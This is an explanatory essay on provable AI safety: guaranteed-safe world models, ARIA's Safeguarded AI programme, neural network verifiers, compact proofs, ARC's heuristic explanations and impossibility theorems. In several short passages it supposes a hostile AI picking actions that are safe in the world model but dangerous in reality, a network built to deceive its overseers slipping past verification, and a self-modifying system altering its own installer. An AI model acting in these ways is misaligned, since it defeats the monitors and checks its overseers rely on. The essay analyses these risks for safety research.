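Dalrymple and colleagues also see advantages for companies and governments. Regulators could inspect the specification and debate it in public. Countries that don't trust each other could check the same certificate, much as inspections have supported nuclear treaties. A good world model would also be reusable, so the second AI at the waterworks would cost much less to verify than the first. Shah's standard is that a tool matters if it makes safety cheap enough for everyone, and by that standard reuse could be the best argument for the approach.

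### One in a million

The guarantee holds only under model W, so it matters how likely the model is to be incomplete. Suppose the engineers add the known ways in which pumps and sensors fail to their model, and the verifier proves that the chance of an unsafe chlorine level in the next year is at most one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the model omits something relevant. Perhaps nobody told the engineers that a neighbouring works sometimes sends in water that already contains chlorine.

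Call the 5% δ, and let *q* be the chance of an unsafe level if something is missing. Then

total risk ≤ (1 − δ) × ε + δ × *q*.

If *q* is 10%, the total risk is 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00500095, or about 1 in 200. More than 99.9% of that risk comes from the possible error in the model. If an omission is certain to lead to disaster, the total risk is about 1 in 20.

If the engineers improve the proof so that ε falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the total risk falls by only about 0.02%. Finding half of the possible omissions would halve it. The two sources of risk would be equal only if *q* were 1 in 50,000, which would mean that nearly every omission was harmless.

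A hostile AI could make *q* much larger. It might notice the connection to the neighbouring works before the engineers did, and choose doses that were safe in the model but dangerous in the real pipes. A weak or indifferent AI would choose such doses only by accident.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want the world model to include its own uncertainty. They give the example of a model whose chance of being wrong at each step is at most η. If a proof covers *n* steps, the system should meet the specification with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ. If η is 1 in 100,000 per hour, this lower bound is 99.98% over a day but only about 92% over a year. This is one reason to verify the system for a short period and then verify it again.

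Engineers who include their uncertainty about the model can no longer claim that the risk is one in a million. If they think there is a 5% chance that they have missed something, and can't say what effect it would have, a verifier that accounts for this will return a bound of about 5%. The 5% itself is a judgement that no proof checker can confirm, perhaps based on how often earlier models turned out to be incomplete.

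Monitoring reduces *q*. If the chlorine level after an hour is 3.1 and the model allowed at most 2.8, the model is wrong, and the system should switch to its backup and call an engineer. Suppose this catches nine out of ten omissions before they cause harm. The total risk then falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2,000. A thousandfold better proof would reduce it far less. But monitoring helps only when the error shows up before the harm, and a backup that relies on the same faulty model might fail too.

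Faster provers could also reduce model error indirectly, by making it practical for engineers to use larger models that cover more possibilities, including the neighbouring works. Someone would still have to think of each possibility to include it in the model.

### Proof as the only path

Two of Dalrymple's co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had already made a stronger claim. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

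Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using AI to discover useful knowledge and algorithms, then having AI rewrite these as ordinary code that carries a proof of its own safety. They don't expect the finished programs to be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. Manufacturers everywhere would build chips that run a program only if it comes with a suitable proof. Drones, factories and DNA synthesisers would check proofs before acting. They compare these restrictions to laws of physics, because a program couldn't break them however intelligent it was.

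They argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit a vulnerability.

The first step is true of theorems, but an attacker can also look for a false assumption. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware underneath, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same part of a memory chip so many times that nearby bits change value. A theorem about software usually assumes that memory keeps what a program puts in it. Tegmark and Omohundro would verify the chips too, which removes this vulnerability and leaves a smaller set of assumptions about physics and manufacturing.

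The second step may be right about large, carelessly built systems. But a system can be safe even if nobody can prove it. A program written in 1980 to search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and to open a dam if it found one, would have been harmless, but nobody could have proved this until the 1990s. So proof may be the only way to guarantee safety, as Tegmark and Omohundro say, but it doesn't follow that people need proof to build a system they can control.

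Their plan also needs the right specifications. Some are easy to write, such as a rule that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. The plan leaves requirements like not driving humanity extinct for later. But they also write that anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI never lies or invents bioweapons must impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. This would require formal definitions of lying and of a bioweapon, which are as hard to write as the other alignment theorems.

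If every powerful chip could run only proven programs, the strategic situation would surely change, because this would determine who could run dangerous AI. Most of the change would come from governments and manufacturers agreeing to build such chips and replace the old ones. Omohundro accepts that an AI hidden on unprotected hardware would be a serious problem, and thinks the period before everyone adopts the new infrastructure would be the most dangerous.

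### How much of the world fits in a model

Andrew Dickson, who has written the longest critique of these proposals, thinks that supporters expect to prove failure rates of 0% in the physical world. That fairly describes some of Tegmark and Omohundro's language. But Agustin Martinez Suñe pointed out in reply that it doesn't fit the 2024 framework, where a specification can allow some probability of harm.

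Dickson's other objections don't depend on this. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules. Even with complete rules, the calculations would be enormous. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell for 20 minutes, which was about the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has around 36 trillion cells. Finally, engineers would have to measure the state of the world before they could predict anything. When scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would need more than a million petabytes.

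He also gives the example, which Ammann quotes, of software that engineers verified for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. They proved that the program would run as designed, but not that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't crash the computer.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier version of the objection about physics from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. Omohundro replies to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that the remaining mysteries concern extreme conditions such as black holes and the early universe. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a specification can require a system to stay within conditions where the theory is known to work.

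I think Omohundro is probably right that new physics isn't the main danger. The waterworks engineers measure the decay of chlorine rather than deriving it from particle physics, and they choose a range that covers the measurements with some margin. The risk is that the decay rate falls outside that range because they measured only in summer, or because a factory upstream starts releasing a new chemical.

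Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, rather than having to verify whatever already exists. Chipmakers follow design rules so that they can predict how a chip will behave without simulating every electron. Similarly, the waterworks could install a valve that physically can't release more than a certain dose, so its model wouldn't need to cover larger doses.

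People can't redesign everything an AI affects, though. One programmer asked Omohundro to imagine proving that a program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database on the internet. The verifier would need a model of every system the program might contact, including the bugs their owners hadn't found. Building such a model is far beyond what anyone can do, even though computers are about as easy to model as anything in the world.

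Ammann answers the objections about complexity and measurement with overapproximation. For example, engineers can show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without knowing the position of every molecule. They can also leave out detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation where the soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to model. Three imaginary springs approximated the rubber well enough for the robot to beat most people. A crude model can be very useful, but this one doesn't provide a safety guarantee because, as Ammann notes, nobody had proved a limit on the error in the springs.

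Human behaviour is harder to approximate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of things that people might do, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. That could work for a car, because there is a limit to how fast pedestrians can move. It wouldn't work for a chatbot, since somebody could react to almost any message by doing something terrible. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas where the science is solid and chaotic effects don't dominate.

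One commenter asked her what fraction of economically valuable work the approach would cover. This matters because companies make a lot of money from AI that talks to people. If the approach covers only grids and supply chains, a company could run a verified controller and still run an unrestricted general model elsewhere.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the safety problem, because the developer now has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer people to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

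Moving a problem can still be useful. The engineers state in their equation that at most 30% of the chlorine disappears each hour, and a visiting chemist might notice that this is wrong. The chemist couldn't find the same assumption among a network's billions of weights. However, an explicit model is easiest to audit when it's small, and one large enough to cover a city's economy might be nearly as hard to read as the network.

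Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, so the objection applies to all of them. That's true, but the approaches don't all fail in the same way. If the engineers test the AI on the actual pipes for a month, the neighbouring works can affect the results even if nobody thought of them. A proof can't cover anything that isn't in the model, though it covers rare combinations of events that a month of testing might miss.

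They also suggest that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. That doesn't seem to follow. An AI might understand the world well enough to find one harmful plan that works, even if no one could write a model that rules out every harmful plan. And if the AI did have such a model, people would still have to extract it and check that the AI hadn't deliberately left something out.

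In the comments on Ammann's post, a critic who is evidently Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood systems when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about powerful AI in general when they argue that it's important. He calls the research programme "vaporware", though he would love to see a demonstration, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee.

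The complaint about switching seems fair to me, but the point about monitoring doesn't, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring is how people find out that the model is wrong. Planning for monitoring does make "guaranteed" a misleading word, though, since it means the designers expect that the guarantee could fail.

### The DNA proposal

Much of this argument has been about the example of terrorists who might use AI to design a virus and then order its genes from companies that already sell custom DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI for biochemical design "would not synthesize designs unless they were provably safe for humans", and that synthesisers wouldn't operate without a proof of safety.

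Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that the machine must prove that a given piece of DNA is harmless. He said such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in our own bodies does.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had meant something much easier. A biosafety board would list the sequences it considered safe, and the proof would only have to show that the machine couldn't make anything else. The original wording supports Hatfield-Dodds's reading, at least for the design AI. But the list is a better idea, because engineers could prove that the machine kept to it without knowing any biology. The biologists on the board would still have to decide what was safe, and could make mistakes. A researcher with a new vaccine would also have to wait for the board to approve it.

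Dalrymple and colleagues mention two other versions. One is a synthesiser that provably can't make certain named pathogens. This would let most researchers work freely, but the proof wouldn't cover a new virus. The other is an AI that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a cautious limit, which again depends on most of the biology that Hatfield-Dodds complained about.

Dickson thinks this last version would require simulating whole human bodies for years. Ammann disagrees. She says one could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by modelling each of its proteins next to each protein on the surface of human cells, using a patch of membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres. If no pair would let the virus in, it can't infect anybody. The method would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would be a sound overapproximation.

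This is a clever way to reduce the problem, and much easier than simulating a body, but the guarantee covers only viruses that enter human cells. It wouldn't stop someone from ordering the gene for a poison and putting it into bacteria, or from making a virus that kills wheat. People could add a test for each of these threats, but only if they thought of them first. Ammann herself says that her wider plan, which includes a stock of antibodies and an outbreak detection system, is too hard for current technology.

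Even a correct proof about a synthesiser might not apply to the machine in the laboratory. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine's wiring matched the proof and that nobody had added a back door. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic labels that tie a proof to a particular system. The buyer would then have to trust the factory that attached the labels, or send somebody to inspect it.

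### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to build such systems is a British government programme with a budget of £59 million, according to the *Safeguarded AI* page of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple ("davidad") designed the programme and was its first director. His aim, as ARIA quotes it, was to use general-purpose AI to build specialised systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

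The plan, from early 2024, had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would create a language for world models and specifications, along with tools for checking proofs. Machine-learning teams would train AI to use the tools. Other teams would apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids. If these demonstrations were valuable enough, they might persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

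In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA dropped the main phase of the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon have most of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

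ARIA later cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications too, although existing projects could finish. The original aim was to show that companies could offer powerful AI through something safer than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA said that events had by then disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity.

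Ammann took over as director in spring 2026, and Dalrymple, who had led the programme for almost three years, became a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the change as normal for an agency that usually appoints directors for three years.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient. This is a big strategic change. If every developer had to use a gatekeeper, the gatekeepers could limit what dangerous AI did anywhere. Good voluntary tools are a useful part of a portfolio, but they do nothing about a developer who chooses not to use them.

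Ammann wants a common language that can describe smooth physical changes, the separate steps of a program, ordinary probabilities, and the kind of uncertainty the engineers had about *k*. A specification in this language could limit how likely a harmful outcome is compared with doing nothing. Her team also wants AI to find certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to discover but easy to check. The interval from 0.5 to 4 was the certificate for the waterworks, since two lines of arithmetic showed that the level would never leave it. For a power grid, the certificate might be a neural network.

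Ammann thinks that in climate science or economics, verifiers might have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct. This is a sensible aim, but a consistent model can still leave out relevant parts of the world, such as a neighbouring waterworks.

A project to make the supply of medicines more reliable shows how much work comes before any proof. The team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains, and is now developing AI tools with industrial partners. ARIA's description doesn't include a measured improvement in safety or a bound on the chance of failure, so it gives little evidence about whether the finished system would be safe.

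Concentrating on cybersecurity makes success more likely, because engineers can describe software much more completely than they can describe hospitals or viruses. For the same reason, success there would be weak evidence against Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, who doubt that anyone can model the rest of the world well enough. A better test would be a verified controller that ran a real grid or water system for several years, with a record of how often its surroundings did something the model had ruled out.

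## Proofs about trained neural networks

A gatekeeper can keep the waterworks within its chlorine limits even if no one understands the AI that proposes the doses. But to know whether the robot they trained has learned to head for exits or for green signs, developers would need a theorem about the trained network itself.

A trained network is a fixed calculation, so people can prove things about it. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple function, and passes the output to the next layer. A typical theorem has the form "for every input in this set, the output has this property". For the maze robot, the set could be every maze of a certain size with the green sign anywhere, and the property could be that the robot reaches the exit. For an AI that works in the world at large, nobody can write down either the set of situations or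 the property.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

Suppose the waterworks passes its chlorine reading *x* through a network with two neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and an output *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1)
*y* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1

Many networks use the function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If *x* is at least 1, then *y* = 2*x* − (*x* − 1) − 1 = *x*, so this network outputs the reading unchanged.

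In a large network nobody can spot such a shortcut. A verifier can use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that must contain it. If *x* is between 2.9 and 3.1, then *h*₁ is between 2.9 and 3.1 and *h*₂ is between 1.9 and 2.1. The lower bound on *y* combines the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂, which gives 2 × 2.9 − 2.1 − 1 = 2.7. The upper bound is 2 × 3.1 − 1.9 − 1 = 3.3.

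This proves that *y* is between 2.7 and 3.3 for every reading in the range, including untested ones. But the proven range for *y* is three times as wide as the real one. The lower bound uses *x* = 2.9 for one neuron and *x* = 3.1 for the other, even though *x* can't have both values at once.

The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose engineers feed the output into a second copy of the network, and then a third.

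| Copies | Proven range | Real range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 to 3.9 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 to 5.7 | 2.9 to 3.1 |

The waterworks aims to keep the level between 0.5 and 4. Interval arithmetic can prove that the output stays within those limits for two copies but not for three, even though the third copy does not change the output.

One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces and bound the output over each piece separately. Three equal pieces are enough for three copies, but each further copy needs three times as many pieces. The work also multiplies with each added input, so cutting the ranges of ten sensors into three pieces each gives 59,049 combinations.

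Another remedy is to track formulas instead of ranges. A verifier that records *h*₁ as *x* and *h*₂ as *x* − 1 finds that *y* is exactly *x*, however many copies there are. This works less well if *x* might be on either side of 1, because *h*₂ then follows a bent line. The verifier has to enclose the bend between two straight lines, which brings back some of the slack, and a large network can have millions of bends.

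### What current tools can verify

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition where researchers compare their verifiers. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines both remedies: it tracks straight-line formulas and splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. A team at Stony Brook University built the second-place verifier, vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. AI can evidently speed up work on verifiers as well as on proofs.

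The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. Many of them concern small changes to one input. In an image problem, for instance, the tool must either prove that no slight change to the pixels of a given picture alters the network's label, or find a change that does. Other problems concern controllers. The oldest set uses 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Other networks predict when an aircraft part will wear out or suggest settings for a power grid.

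The networks range from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier from 2014, is used in only 18 of the problems. Frontier language models are transformers, a type of network that is harder to verify because it uses more complicated functions than ReLU. One set of problems uses two transformers that classify images, each with at most 76,000 weights. Their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they label only about 60% of pictures correctly.

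Kimi K2, an open language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition and 13 million times as many as the larger of those two transformers.

The problems closest to chatbot safety are in a set called safeNLP. A language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The tool must prove that the small network gives the same answer for every point in a box around the sentence and some paraphrases. The language model isn't part of the theorem, and a new paraphrase could fall outside the box.

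Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. In one of the competition's sources, a network trained this way sorts small pictures into ten categories with 83.5% accuracy, while ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same pictures. For 66% of the pictures, the verifier could prove that the network's answer was right and would stay the same under tiny changes to the picture. When the permitted changes were four times as large, a network trained for them was 57% accurate, and the verifier could prove the same for 35% of the pictures. Even for networks like these, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on about 5% of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

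The tools can also be wrong, because they are ordinary programs and no small kernel like Lean's checks their results. The organisers therefore deduct 150 points for a false answer and award 10 for a correct one, and some problems exist purely to catch unsound tools. Verifiers also often treat arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, so the network that runs can behave slightly differently from the one in the theorem.

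Faster and more reliable tools would help with controllers and perhaps with filters, but for a language model the main difficulty is choosing what to prove. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a pixel changes slightly, so it makes sense to prove that an image classifier's label stays the same. The same requirement doesn't suit a language model, because changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

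### Compact proofs

A theorem about how well a network does across all its inputs would be more useful than one about inputs close to a single picture. Running the network on every input would prove such a theorem, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of possible inputs grows. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten the proof by using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a human-readable algorithm from a network's weights.

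One experiment used 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer and about 8,000 weights. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison. On average the models got 99.92% of them right.

The models used a simple method. A transformer gives each item in its input a weight, called attention, and these models gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. They then copied what they had attended to. If the input contains 40 and 41, 41 gets most of the attention, so the model outputs 41.

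Each proof has two parts. A mathematical argument shows that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any model of this type, never returns more than the model's true accuracy. Then a computer carries out the calculation on a particular model. Most of the proof consists of that calculation, so its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of doing it, including these:

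| Method | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

Each simplified input contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model gets every simplified version of an input right, it must also get the input right. Checking the simplified inputs instead saves a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points.

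To shorten the proof further, they replaced parts of the model with simpler approximations and assumed the worst case for the remainder. This loses much more accuracy. The correction in the table addresses the same problem as in the two-neuron example, where bounding two terms separately lets a shared variable take two values at once. Without the correction, the guarantee falls by half.

The guarantees were better for models that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. A compact proof can therefore test whether researchers have understood a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use and lists follow-up studies by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Wu's team studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran only three times as fast as checking every input, and guaranteed at least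 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

A threefold saving is of little use for a frontier model, which has far too many possible inputs for anyone to check a third of them. The method also has a deeper problem, which Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. One important table of numbers in their model is the product of four smaller tables. Simplifying the product directly introduced only a small error, but simplifying each of the four and assuming their errors combined in the worst way gave a bound so much larger than the real error that the guarantee became worthless.

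In practice the errors mostly cancelled out. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for this, in which case better interpretability wouldn't fix the problem. They suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what typically happens instead.

### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has pursued heuristic explanations as an alternative to proof for several years. A heuristic explanation is a structured argument for an estimate of how a network behaves, which researchers can revise as they learn more. ARC's researchers expect that most interesting facts about a large network will have no proof of manageable length.

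Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu developed the basic idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). The estimate treats two quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection between them, which it then has to take into account.

Suppose a network makes 100 small errors, each of which pushes its output up or down by 0.01, and a total error of 0.5 would be dangerous. A proof has to cover the case where they all push the same way and total 1, so it can't rule out a dangerous total. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that the total reaches 0.5 is about one in two million. But if 60 of them share a cause and always push the same way as each other, a dangerous total becomes likely.

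ARC hopes to use such explanations to notice when a system is behaving well for an unusual reason. In the training mazes, the explanation for the sign-following robot's success would be that it moves towards green signs and the signs mark the exits. If somebody moves a sign, the second part of the explanation is no longer true, and a monitor could raise an alarm before the robot moves. Nobody would have to define the robot's goal, which is a large advantage over the alignment theorems people have tried to write.

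Another use is estimating the risk of failures too rare to appear in tests. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss the failure, but an estimate based on the weights might still account for it.

The weakness is that independence is only a presumption. In a system that had learned to hide a dangerous behaviour, the relevant parts would be connected in ways that nobody had pointed out. The approach works only if someone can find those connections, which requires that their explanations be short enough to find.

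In 2025 ARC concentrated on the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computing. Progress is easy to measure by comparing the two estimates. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had put a lot of work into one with 432 but hadn't fully explained it.

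### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC also wants a precise mathematical question answered. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. Neyman published a version of this principle for computer circuits in February 2025.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which take a string of 0s and 1s and return a string of the same length, with a different output for every input. Let *C* be a reversible circuit on strings of 3*n* digits, and let P(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

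There is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes a circuit *C* and a string π, such that:

- for every *C* with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of *C* for which V(*C*, π) = 1; and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, there is no such π.

"Polynomial" means the running time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. A random circuit here consists of many small reversible parts chosen at random.

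A random circuit would have property P only by an extraordinary coincidence. If *n* is 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. Each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so the expected number of such cases is about 1,024. The chance of finding none is roughly *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with property P therefore almost certainly has some special structure, and the conjecture is that a short string π can always describe it.

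V may accept some circuits that lack property P, provided that it rejects nearly all random ones, so the string doesn't have to prove P. This weaker requirement matters because the question of whether a logical formula has no solution can always be converted into the question of whether some circuit has property P. If every circuit with the property had a short proof of it, every unsolvable formula would have a short proof that it was unsolvable. That would mean NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

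If NP and coNP are equal, the conjecture is true, because V can check the short proofs. An unconditional refutation would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, which would settle the P versus NP problem. A refutation that relies on an unproven assumption from cryptography is probably more realistic. A proof of the conjecture would have to show that V exists, ideally by describing it.

The conjecture was open when Neyman published it. Mathematicians or AI provers can work on it without first deciding what "aligned" means, which is unusual for a question in alignment. Even learning only whether it is true would be of some use, since a refutation would give ARC reason to suspect that some striking behaviour has no checkable explanation. A proof would be encouraging, but it might not show how to find π. Trained networks also aren't random circuits, so a network built to deceive its overseers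 could be one of the exceptions that V wrongly accepts.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Some researchers argue that proofs of safety for advanced AI are impossible in principle. Most of their arguments are based on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

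To see why, suppose an algorithm could always determine whether a program will ever order a chlorine dose above 4. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and orders a dose of 5 if M finishes. The new program orders an overdose exactly when M finishes, so the algorithm could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, and engineers regularly do. The theorem also allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know".

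A single run of a neural network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't cause this difficulty. In principle, one could try every input, as Gross and colleagues did. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions. No known method avoids such a search in every case. For example, one set of competition problems consists of networks that encode logical formulas, so verifying each network is as hard as solving its formula.

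In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) relies partly on this kind of worst-case hardness to argue that perfectly safe AI through machine learning is logically impossible. But worst-case hardness concerns the hardest networks, and developers can choose which network to build.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove something that sounds more alarming: no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. Their definitions are unusual:

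- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The basic proof uses a program that runs the system, A, to check whether the program itself always finishes. The program runs forever if A outputs "yes" and stops otherwise. If A never outputs a false claim, it can't output "yes", because the program would then run forever, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and prove that the program always finishes, but A can never output that answer, so it isn't an AGI.

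The theorem is correct, but it uses "safe" to mean accurate, so a system that truthfully explained how to poison a town's water would count as safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use better names for the same ideas, and both versions note that looser definitions could be useful in practice. They also prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities.

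The gap seems to pose little danger. An AI that declines to answer one question about itself could still run a waterworks or prove the Riemann hypothesis. People can answer the question only by assuming that A is accurate, and another AI could answer it the same way.

A preprint from June 2026 deals with systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, represents self-modification as a computable function Φ that takes a program and returns its next version. A safety property P is a set of acceptable behaviours, and a modification preserves safety if the old and new versions are either both safe or both unsafe. The theorem is that no algorithm can always determine whether Φ preserves P, provided that:

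- the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour;
- a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too; and
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "Φ preserves this program's status", which some programs have and others lack. This step seems right, but Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even if we know a system is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be safe. That doesn't follow, and it is false in the preprint's own example, where a program is safe if it produces an output for every input, and Φ returns a program that produces an output for at most one input. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always correct.

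The argument is mistaken because the theorem covers programs that aren't known to be safe now, and all of the difficulty in the example comes from that. The conclusion still holds for some other kinds of self-modification. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers one particular question correctly, and its next version will answer that question the way the current version answers a different one. Knowing that the current version is safe doesn't tell us how it answers the other question, and no algorithm can determine that in every case.

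Gumbau Mezquita also claims that only narrow AI can have lasting guarantees. But the preprint defines a general system as one that can modify itself without restriction, so any system whose modifications are restricted counts as narrow, however capable it is. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if developers permit only a small, fixed set of changes.

### Systems designed for proof

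Developers can design a system and its proof together and reject any design they can't verify, so they don't have to verify an arbitrary program.

The waterworks could do this even with a controller that improves itself. Suppose engineers prove that version 1 keeps the chlorine between 0.5 and 4 in their model of the pipes. A small, fixed program then installs a new version only if it comes with a checked proof of the same property. Every installed version therefore keeps the chlorine within those limits in the model, however many versions follow. Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle, because the installer doesn't have to decide whether every possible program has the property. The guarantee holds only if no version can alter the installer.

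The installer will reject some safe improvements because nobody has found a proof for them. Better theorem provers would make these rejections rarer, perhaps by a lot. For a controller with a few inputs, engineers could also keep the network small and train it to be verifiable, as many of the competition's designers do.

It is much less clear how to do this for a system as capable as a frontier model. Developers get such capability by training very large networks without knowing in advance what methods the networks will learn, and would then have to prove properties of the trained network. A company that insisted on proofs would have to give up some capability or find another way to produce it, while its competitors could continue as before.

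## Using proof checkers on the work of untrusted AI systems

Developers could also check a network's work instead of verifying the network itself. The AI would supply a program or a piece of mathematics, along with a formal proof that it is correct. A small, trusted proof checker would check the proof, and people would read only the statement being proved. They would not need to know the network's goal, because a proof's validity does not depend on whether the AI that wrote it is friendly or hostile.

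According to the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, the ideal would be a proof that the model outputs only safe code, whatever anyone asks it. Nobody can prove this about a frontier model. Checking each program as it arrives is far easier, and it is just as good for someone who only wants to run that program.

Mike Dodds works at Galois, which verifies software for clients such as Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In the abstract of his lecture *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?* (2026), he argues that difficult mathematics has always held formal verification back. If AI makes the mathematics easy, engineers might verify AI-written code as fast as it is written. Kleppmann argues in *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* that people save little time with AI if they have to review its code by hand, but could use proven code without reading it.

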